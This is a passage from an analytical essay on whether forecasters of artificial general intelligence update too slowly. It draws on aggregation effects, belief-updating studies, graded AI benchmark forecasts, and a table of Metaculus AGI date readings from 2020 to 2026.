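If all 300 forecasters say 2050 and they begin switching to 2035 one at a time, the weighted median stays at 2050 until about 22 of them have switched, then jumps to 2035. An unweighted median would stay at 2050 until about 150 had switched. In a real crowd the dates are spread out, so the median moves gradually, but the shift takes a similar number of updates. Twenty-two updates take about a week at three a day, and more than seven months at three a month. The popular AGI questions probably get updates often enough that old forecasts can explain days or weeks of drift, but not years.

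The weighting also lets a few recent visitors move the crowd's date a long way. If a dramatic release attracts 22 enthusiasts, they may briefly control the median, which will move back when the regular forecasters next update. On a chart this would look like hype, even if no individual had overreacted to the release.

Forecasters leaving can have a similar effect. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters are at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the one at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50% without anyone changing their mind.

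Anyone with the individual forecasts can check for these effects by looking only at those made in a given month. If these are already at 2035 while the published median is still falling, old forecasts are causing the lag. If each month's new forecasts are only slightly earlier than the previous month's, the lag has another cause, although the mix of forecasters may also have changed. *Kairosis* proposes an aggregation method that would make this check more systematic. The method estimates when the distribution of forecasts last changed and gives most weight to forecasts made since then. A lag that disappears under this method probably came from the aggregation.

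### What happens when there is no news

Looking at quiet months, those without major AI releases, would help tell these explanations apart. If forecast dates move because of genuine surprises, they should move earlier around major releases and slip slightly later in between. Slow updating, herding and old forecasts in a median would all keep a date moving earlier after the news has stopped. A researcher would have to choose the quiet months in advance, which has become harder as AI releases have become more frequent.

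The table covers the case where the original news pointed to earlier AGI. More than one explanation can be true at once, and a combination may hide the pattern each would produce alone.

| Explanation | Pattern in the dates | Quiet months afterwards | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction | Shrinking steps in one direction | Dates keep moving earlier | No momentum across many questions, or bad news absorbed at once |
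| Herding | Followers approach the early movers and the spread narrows | Followers keep moving earlier | People who can't see the consensus move just as far |
| Hype | Dates pass the warranted date and then return | Earlier at first, then later by more than no-news drift | Dates stay early after the excitement fades |
| Run of surprising news | Any pattern, including steady steps | Slightly later | Repeated moves earlier with no news to explain them |
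| Old forecasts in a median | The crowd's date trails behind newly made forecasts | Earlier as people replace old forecasts | New forecasts move as slowly as the published median |
| Learning that the trend is faster | Shrinking steps, much like underreaction | Earlier only if measured progress still beats expectations | One-year forecasts miss by as much as ever while the trend is steady |

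## How forecasters revise on questions that have been settled

Researchers can check whether people usually revise too little or too much by studying forecasts of elections, wars and ball games, which have plenty of known outcomes and independent news. AGI forecasts have no known outcomes and little independent news. The findings from other subjects are a sensible starting assumption about AGI forecasters, though some apply poorly to them.

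### Forecasting world events

The largest body of evidence on individuals comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast world events from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Augenblick and Rabin ran their movement test on the data up to 2014, which included 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 events. Belief movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. The two would be equal on average if the forecasters were rational.

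The excess was 0.0137 per revision. If it were the same at every probability, a forecast of 80% would fall by an average of 2.3 points at the next revision, and a forecast of 20% would rise by the same amount. These moves towards 50% are predictable, but critics of AGI forecasts complain about forecasts that keep moving in the same direction.

Augenblick and Rabin consider careless reporting an implausible explanation for the excess movement, because they calculate that it would require random errors with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points in forecasts near 50%. Some people also consistently showed more excess movement than others. Among those who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. The organisers paid volunteers for taking part and not for accuracy, so people with money at stake might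 have done better.

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the same tournament to examine which habits go with accuracy. It covers 515 people and 481 questions, half of which were open for 81 days or less. It splits each person's questions at random into two halves and uses the person's revisions in one half to predict their accuracy in the other, so that a few lucky questions couldn't create a link between habits and accuracy.

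The average participant made two forecasts per question, which differed by 20 percentage points. People who made frequent, small revisions were the most accurate. Their average Brier score was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. People who made rare, large revisions scored 0.43. The "superforecasters", whom the organisers picked from the top 2% each year, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

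Atanasov and colleagues measured the number and size of revisions, not their direction, so their finding is not a defence of AGI forecasters who have moved their dates earlier in small steps. Repeated movement in one direction, as in the AGI record, scores the same on both measures as movement back and forth. For example, a forecaster who goes from 30% to 33%, 36% and 39% makes as many revisions, of the same size, as one who goes from 30% to 33%, back to 30% and up to 33% again.

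Small revisions didn't themselves make forecasters accurate. Those who made them mostly had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions up to 30% smaller, the final forecasts got worse by as much as 4%. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones, which suggests slight underreaction.

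Yet when Atanasov and colleagues applied Augenblick and Rabin's measure, they found too much movement on average, and only the forecasters who revised in small steps moved about the right amount. The two results are compatible because someone who starts with a bad forecast can correct it too little and still show too much movement on this measure. Suppose the evidence warrants 50%, and a forecaster starts at 80% and then revises to 60%. A larger revision would have helped her. But her movement is 0.04 and her uncertainty has *risen* by 0.08, so her excess movement is 0.12. Since first forecasts differed so much in quality, this probably explains part of the excess in the tournament.

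### Prices and an algorithm

Augenblick and Rabin ran the same test on Betfair, a British betting exchange, treating prices as probabilities. They used 7.4 million prices from about 286,000 sporting events, keeping at most one price a minute to reduce trading noise. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 4.6%, but by only 1.2% after they removed very small trades. American football had the largest excess of the five sports, at 16%. Traders who see a predictable pattern in these prices can make money by betting against it, which may be why the prices show so little of the excess movement found in individual forecasts.

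A third dataset had no human forecasters. FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play by looking up what happened in similar past games. Over 11,753 games, its forecasts moved about 7% too little. One possible reason is that baseball had changed since those past games, and a lead that used to win 90% of the time now won more often. AGI forecasters who estimate the pace of progress from earlier decades could make the same kind of mistake without any psychological bias.

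### Weak news and strong news

Laboratory experiments have mostly found underreaction, the opposite of the tournament result. In a 2019 review, the economist Daniel Benjamin called it "by far the dominant direction of bias". Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that nobody had tested how people respond to weak evidence, which is most of what they see in daily life. Benjamin's review covers 21 papers with about 500 standard experimental conditions, and in those that showed people a single signal, the signal was always at least 60% reliable.

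Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people two decks of cards, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and drew one card, and each participant estimated the chance that the card came from each deck. The mix of suits varied between rounds, so a card could be almost worthless as evidence or about 95% reliable. Nearly everyone revised their estimates in the right direction, but they treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and strong evidence as weaker than it was.

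The explanation Augenblick and colleagues offer is that people usually know which way a piece of news points but not how far it should move them. They hedge by assuming something middling, which is too much for weak news and too little for strong news. In the 2023 draft of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues fitted the curve

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76,

where strength is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the number of times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The crossover comes at a card that is 64% reliable, or a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

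Here is what the curve would imply for a forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance:

| How many times likelier the news is if AGI arrives by 2035 | Correct new probability | Probability on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32% | 33% |
| 1.8 | 44% | 44% |
| 4 | 63% | 57% |
| 20 | 90% | 77% |

Card decks are very different from real forecasting, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at various points in a hypothetical game. The fans overreacted to first-quarter baskets, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to fourth-quarter baskets, which can be strong evidence. The shift from overreaction to underreaction came in the third quarter.

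Betting prices follow the same pattern. They move more than uncertainty falls early in games and less late in games, so the Betfair average is near-perfect partly because these opposite errors offset each other. Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, allow a similar test because their prices imply probabilities for where the index will be on a fixed date. Those probabilities moved back and forth too much until about two weeks before that date, and after that too little or about the right amount.

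In the 2023 draft, Augenblick and colleagues regressed average movement on the average fall in uncertainty. Rational prices would give a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.81 and 0.95 for the five sports, and 0.68 for the options, or 0.73 after adjusting for investors' dislike of risk.

### What this predicts for AI news

Minor AI news comes out nearly every day, and major releases come out occasionally. If AGI forecasters behave like the people in these experiments, their forecasts should move too much on minor news and partly reverse afterwards. After a major release, their forecasts should move too little at first, then keep moving the same way as later evidence confirms what the release already showed. Share prices similarly tend to keep drifting in the same direction after a company announces surprising earnings.

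This result can be reconciled with the finding that inflation forecasters were least sluggish after shocks that nobody could miss. That finding was partly about whether people notice the news, and everyone in the card experiment saw the card. A famous release could lead every forecaster to revise at once, but each by too little.

The total error depends on whether the evidence arrives in pieces or all at once. Suppose a forecaster sees ten items of news, each 1.1 times as likely to appear if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't. Together they should raise a 30% forecast to 53%. On the fitted curve, the forecaster ends at 65% after seeing the items one at a time, but at 50% after seeing them all in a single release. People may therefore have raised their forecasts too much in the early 2020s if they learned of progress through many small announcements, or too little if they learned of it mostly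 through a few big releases.

The 65% figure is probably too high, though. When participants saw three cards at once, they gave them less weight than a single card that should have moved them equally far. Forecasters might also give less weight to ten items in a row. Augenblick and colleagues note that their curve's predictions change if one counts signals every three minutes instead of every minute, and nobody knows what the natural unit of AI news is.

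Their theory also assumes that people pay attention to each piece of news and know which way it points. Both assumptions are doubtful for AGI. Many forecasters ignore small news items and look at the question a few times a year, which would make them underreact to weak news. The direction can also be unclear. The Redwood forecaster found reasons in the same steady progress both to raise and to lower one of his probabilities.

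A later paper, *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, models people who neglect several features of the evidence at once, and finds that they do not always overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) compared how people infer something from a signal, as in the card experiment, with how they revise a forecast using the same information. People underreacted when inferring, but Augenblick and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that other tasks can produce overreaction. Predicting an AGI date requires both steps, since a forecaster has to infer how fast AI is improving and then project that progress forward.

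The experiments give little reason to expect all revisions to err in the same direction, so the prediction to test on AGI data is that forecasters err differently in response to small and large news.

### Why a daily check misses slow drift

In its daily check, *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found mostly reversals, with slight one-day momentum on the busiest questions. It is the closest of these studies to AGI forecasting, since Metaculus hosts the best-known AGI questions. The reversals were probably noise, because on a question with few forecasters one odd prediction can shift the median until someone else corrects it. The post estimated the momentum by eye from a chart and expressed little confidence that it applied to any particular question.

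Even a perfect daily check would say almost nothing about drift over years. Imagine a set of long questions. On half of them the forecast drifts from 20% up to 50% over five years, and on the other half it drifts from 80% down to 50%. Each day's forecast also makes a random move of about 0.3 points that has nothing to do with the drift. The drift is 30 points over five years, but only 0.016 points a day, so the noise swamps it. With m for the drift per period and s for the standard deviation of the random moves, the correlation between one change and the next, pooled over all the questions, is

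m² / (m² + s²).

For daily changes, the correlation is 0.003. For yearly changes, the drift is 6 points and the random moves add up to about 5.7, so the correlation is 0.52. The forecasts are the same in both cases and only the interval differs, but anyone looking at the daily figure would conclude that the forecasts were fine. Because the questions close within months, the check also couldn't have found an error that takes five years to correct.

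The evidence from belief movement on Metaculus is also inconclusive. Across 5,335 questions in March 2023, the crowd's forecast moved about 25% more than its uncertainty fell during the second half of each question's life, which is close to the tournament figure. But tests of individual questions found no evidence of a departure from rational updating, and with so little movement on each question, they had little chance of detecting one. Some of the questions also asked for numbers or dates, for which the simple version of the test isn't valid.

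Across 1,374 questions, the crowd was less accurate on those where its forecast moved more, with a correlation of 0.26 between movement and Brier score. This doesn't show that updating made the forecasts worse, because a question that keeps producing surprises will have both more movement and larger errors. Atanasov and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people who answered the same questions, and found that frequent updaters were more accurate.

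### From months to decades

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that closed within months. As of March 2023, Metaculus had only eight questions where one could score a forecast made five years before the question ended.

Short questions can't reveal an error that builds up over time. Take again the forecaster who thinks AGI is 30 units of progress away and expects one unit a year, but suppose the true rate is 1.2. Over an 81-day question she expects 0.22 units and sees 0.27, a difference small enough to attribute to chance, but her AGI date is five years too late. She could have an excellent record on short questions and still have to move her AGI date earlier for years as she learned the true rate.

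Feedback is the other big difference. Tournament forecasters could see their scores and rankings throughout the season, and Betfair traders lose money when they are wrong. Practice also seems to help. In later rounds of the card experiment, people overweighted weak signals less and underweighted strong ones slightly less. AGI forecasters get no score on AGI itself, so any errors they make are likely to be larger and last longer than tournament forecasters' errors.

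The settled questions are some evidence against the idea that people are naturally slow to revise their forecasts, because individuals in the tournament revised too much by one measure and only slightly too little by another. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that AGI forecasters started by assuming the wrong pace of progress, or that they revised too little after a few major releases. The overreaction to weak news gives some support to the hype explanation, but these studies mostly found small errors that reversed quickly, which is different from excitement that pushes forecast dates earlier for several years.

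Forecasters' personal revision habits may carry over best to AGI questions. Between two halves of each forecaster's tournament questions, the frequency of revisions had a correlation of 0.98, and their size had a correlation of 0.79. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using such habits to identify good forecasters when there is no track record, and they mention disruptive technologies as a case where answers come too late. Nobody has shown that the habits persist on questions that last for decades. Still, many AGI forecasters also answer short-term questions about AI, and someone who repeatedly revises too little on those is more likely to be updating slowly on AGI than someone whose AGI date has merely moved earlier several times.

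## Whether settled AI forecasts erred in the same direction

Many short-range questions about AI have been settled, so researchers can check which way the forecasts erred. One bad miss is weak evidence about how people update, but a second miss in the same direction is stronger evidence if the forecasters knew about the first, because they could then have predicted their error.

Most of these questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems.

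### The 2021 benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first batch with the results on 30 June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, the best system scored 6.9% when the forecasting began. The forecasters expected 12.7% a year later, and the result was 50.3%, a level they hadn't expected until about 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether systems can cope with images altered to fool them.

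Other forecasters had not expected the MATH result either. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts were surprisingly aggressive. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the group gave about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3% even by then.

The size of the miss was partly luck, though. The 50.3% came from a system called Minerva, and the result was released on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

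### The milestones of 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, asked 352 AI researchers in 2016 when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded their median dates and found that six milestones had come early and six late. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, notes that language and programming had advanced faster than the researchers expected, while robotics and game playing had advanced more slowly.

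Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and about 740 researchers answered. Alexander, writing in 2023, counted nine milestones that came earlier than their median dates and none that came later. Every median date was 2024 or after, so no milestone could have been late yet, and the lack of late ones isn't evidence of bias.

Three of the nine milestones had also happened before the survey. For example, an AI system beat top poker players in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027. Some respondents may have assumed they were misreading the question.

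The remaining six milestones still look bad for the researchers, because at least five arrived before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect no more than about three of the 29 milestones that were still open to arrive that early. But ChatGPT alone accounts for five of the six, so the early arrivals are closer to one big surprise than to five separate ones.

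The two samples also gave oddly similar waiting times. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later. The 2016 sample expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was right, while the 2022 sample said 2025. Few people answered both surveys, so these differences mostly don't show people revising their forecasts. Alexander suspects that researchers give whatever number of years sounds suitable for a hard problem, whenever they are asked. If so, their forecasts would err in the same direction whenever progress was fast, because they hadn't considered the news rather than because they had given it too little weight.

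### Who corrected after the first miss

In July 2022, already aware of the first Hypermind miss, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, a slight overestimate, and that the MMLU result fell at the 66th, a slight underestimate. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, or a little better.

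Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer and could read Steinhardt's post. They got MATH about right but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Steinhardt had warned in July that their MMLU median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he thought people could reach by combining two published methods. Readers of his results suggested that part of the miss might be due to old forecasts and an interface that limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter.

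The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) during the same months. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to argue about long-term risks, and also asked them some short-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have closed. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

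| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

At least some participants knew about the earlier miss. Steinhardt quotes one who took it "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored. They raised their forecasts by the final stage, but not by enough. This is the best example of underreaction in these records.

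One possible reason, suggested by Nuño Sempere of Samotsvety in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, is that people who do well on short-term questions learn to expect slow change, which may serve them badly when change is fast. The XPT's climate questions fit this explanation. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters came closer because they expected less progress. The same caution made them less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

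### The surveys for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict how the year would go for AI. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
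|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
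| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. So at least one group that follows AI closely no longer leaned heavily in one direction on benchmarks. But most of the respondents were not among the earlier forecasters, so their results can't show that anyone learned from a mistake.

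The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts did worse. Its forecasts vary widely, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation to disagreement between experts, so the median expert can be wrong without every expert being wrong.

In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress, and notes that forecasters in the XPT had made the same error.

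The forecast was too low under the rules of the question, but the gap of several years overstates the error. A reader pointed out that this version of the test had only 15 hard problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in general would still get five or more right about 5% of the time, and taking the best score from several models makes such a lucky result more likely. A 15-problem test therefore can't show how far off the forecast was.

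A later question used a better measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The highest estimate for any model was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the panel began answering. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR added an estimate of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

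The question is still open, but the panel had evidence for a higher forecast. Rising from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December requires one doubling every 216 days. The Redwood forecaster had already reported a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025. If that rate also applies to METR's 80% measure, extending it would have given about 5.5 hours. The XPT also supports a higher forecast, since simply extending past trends beat individual forecasters there.

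### Forecasts that proved too fast

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They checked its first year in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), dividing the actual pace of progress on each measure by the pace in the scenario. In early 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75%.

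The scenario predicted, for example, that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends heavily on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, even on the early-2026 data. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. The AI Futures Project prefers this method because it cares more about what the systems can do.

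One of the weakest results was for how much AI speeds up AI research. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up that already existed in early 2025. They had started from too high a baseline, which is a different mistake from expecting growth to be too fast.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between August 2027 and December 2028. So a scenario can be too fast and still be closer to the truth than a forecast that puts AGI decades away. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, so the slower pace does count against a forecast that someone held.

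Kokotajlo had erred in the other direction before. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that in his 2021 scenario, AI first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, whereas it actually did so in 2022. But the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

Bolder public predictions did much worse than *AI 2027*. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. It also records a forecast giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but none did. Such predictions attract attention because they are extreme, so they are weak evidence about the typical forecaster. Todd found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

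If forecasts vary widely enough, some will always predict progress that is too fast and others progress that is too slow. A shared bias therefore has to be judged from the middle of the group's forecasts, which was usually too low on benchmarks.

### How many separate mistakes there were

Most of these errors are related. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. A forecaster who underestimates that ability will forecast too low on all five, and including more benchmarks will add to her misses without revealing a second mistake.

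If the four XPT outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If one faster trend caused them all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. For the domain experts, the chance rises from 1 in 500 to as much as 8.6%. These higher chances are still low, but if the forecasters made one unlucky guess about a single trend, there is much less reason to call them incompetent.

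The surveys aren't independent either. Minerva caused the first missed forecast on the MATH benchmark and, a few weeks later, the superforecasters' miss. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then caused most of the misses in the 2022 survey of researchers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in late 2024 and raised scores on many benchmarks at once. That makes perhaps three big surprises. If forecasts were equally likely to be too fast or too slow each time, all three would err in the same direction one time in four.

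Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, cites a 2021 analysis of 64 closed AI questions on Metaculus that found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. Prieto's own analysis of 69 closed questions from a later tournament found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

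It therefore seems unlikely that AI forecasters have always tended to predict slow progress. The faster trend explains the change in the direction of their errors more easily than a fixed habit does. Underreaction still helps explain the errors of groups that missed again after a warning, especially the superforecasters in the XPT. The evidence for it is much weaker for Metaculus, whose forecasters corrected within a year.

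### Economic effects

Some people accept that AI has beaten benchmark forecasts but argue that its practical effects have lagged. Prieto's results weakly support this view, since Metaculus forecasts of economic indicators were a little too high, though this could be due to chance. Most of those questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

Revenue forecasts have since erred in the opposite direction. In the AI Digest survey, the three companies' annualised revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included a months-old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, when it actually grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling Epoch AI's figure gives only $19.2 billion.

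How much people use AI and how much it helps them are harder to measure. *AI 2027* predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find many users in 2025, and they did. In a randomised trial, METR found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. A later METR update, quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, suggests that AI was helping developers more by early 2026, although METR considered the new study too confounded to measure the effect cleanly.

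AI revenue was twice the forecast, but the public worried less about AI than forecasters expected. The economic and social forecasts therefore erred in opposite directions, and looking at only one would give a misleading impression of whether people had underestimated AI. Revenue is the better guide to AI's usefulness, because customers are paying for something they want, but it falls far short of showing that AI can do most people's jobs.

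### From a benchmark to an AGI date

A forecaster can badly underestimate a benchmark score without underestimating the chance of early AGI. The score is evidence for early AGI only to the extent that it was more likely if AGI is coming soon than if it isn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to AGI by 2035, and she gave a 10% chance to a score that then happened. If she considered the score about 15% likely with AGI by 2035 and 8% likely without it, her probability of AGI by 2035 should rise to 45%. If her figures were 10.5% and 9.8%, it should rise only to 31%, even though the score surprised her equally in both cases.

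XPT participants made this kind of argument. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected the teams' written reasoning. One team noted that progress in particular areas of AI had been much faster than many experts predicted, but argued that success in particular areas is not AGI. That is a fair reason to hold a date steady, but by conservation of expected evidence, a team that refuses to move its date earlier after a high score can't move it later after a low one.

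Many forecasters treat benchmark scores and AGI dates as connected. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. For them, an error on the scores is evidence about the date. But respondents with later dates forecast the year's results about as accurately, so the survey gave neither group much reason to defer to the other. Epoch AI adds that some people have late dates for reasons other than expecting lower scores. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagrees with Lifland largely over how much benchmarks indicate about AGI.

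The disagreement is partly about which ability will arrive last. If AGI must be able to both pass exams and run a messy project for months, and the second ability will take 30 years, then doubling the speed of progress on exams won't make AGI arrive any sooner.

Programming gives some idea of the gap between benchmark results and useful work. The reader on the AI Futures Project blog also cited METR's finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. When those maintainers' judgments replaced the tests, the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle fell from about 50 minutes to about eight. If that ratio stayed the same while task lengths doubled every 135 days, useful work would trail the benchmark by only about a year. If the ratio grows as tasks get longer, the delay could be far longer, and forecasters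 whose benchmark predictions were too low could still have the right AGI date.

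## The Metaculus AGI dates from 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, Metaculus has collected forecast dates for AGI itself as well as for benchmark scores. In May 2022, Yudkowsky complained that the Metaculus crowd was updating predictably. The crowd's AGI dates did move earlier by decades between 2020 and 2023, but they have since moved in both directions. In October 2026, the forecasts on the two main AGI questions were each within about two and a half years of their March 2023 dates, one later and one earlier.

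### What the two questions require

The older question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which a Metaculus user opened on 18 January 2020. It requires a single system that can do four things. The system must pass a Turing test at the level of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. It must solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell which noun a pronoun refers to. It must score as well as the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages. And it must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

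*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) opened that August and has much harder criteria. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of them. Judges have two hours to identify the system as an AI using text, images and audio. The system must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, average at least 90% on MMLU and do well on a set of programming problems.

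Some critics consider the harder question too demanding, and others consider it too weak. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the question's definition of AGI. The model car requirement is an obvious problem, since AI could do most office work years before a robot can build one. On Manifold, a play-money market site, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, so traders expected a system that met its criteria to fall short of real AGI, but only seven people had traded.

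### The readings

The table collects medians that people wrote down or saved at the time. Several come from a blogger who kept checking the weak question during 2022, in New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) and *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022). Others come from Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) and Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). Most of the rest come from saved copies of the Metaculus pages.

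| Date of reading | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | | Lifeboat Foundation |
| During 2020 | 2033 | about 2070 | New Savanna, 80,000 Hours |
| 2021 to early April 2022 | 2040s | | New Savanna |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 | | New Savanna |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | | New Savanna |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | | New Savanna |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | | New Savanna |
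| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | | New Savanna |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Chris_Leong |
| 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | | Lifeboat Foundation |
| About October 2024 | 12 November 2027 | | Metaculus |
| About October 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | Metaculus |
| Late 2024 | | 29 November 2031 | Metaculus |
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
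| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

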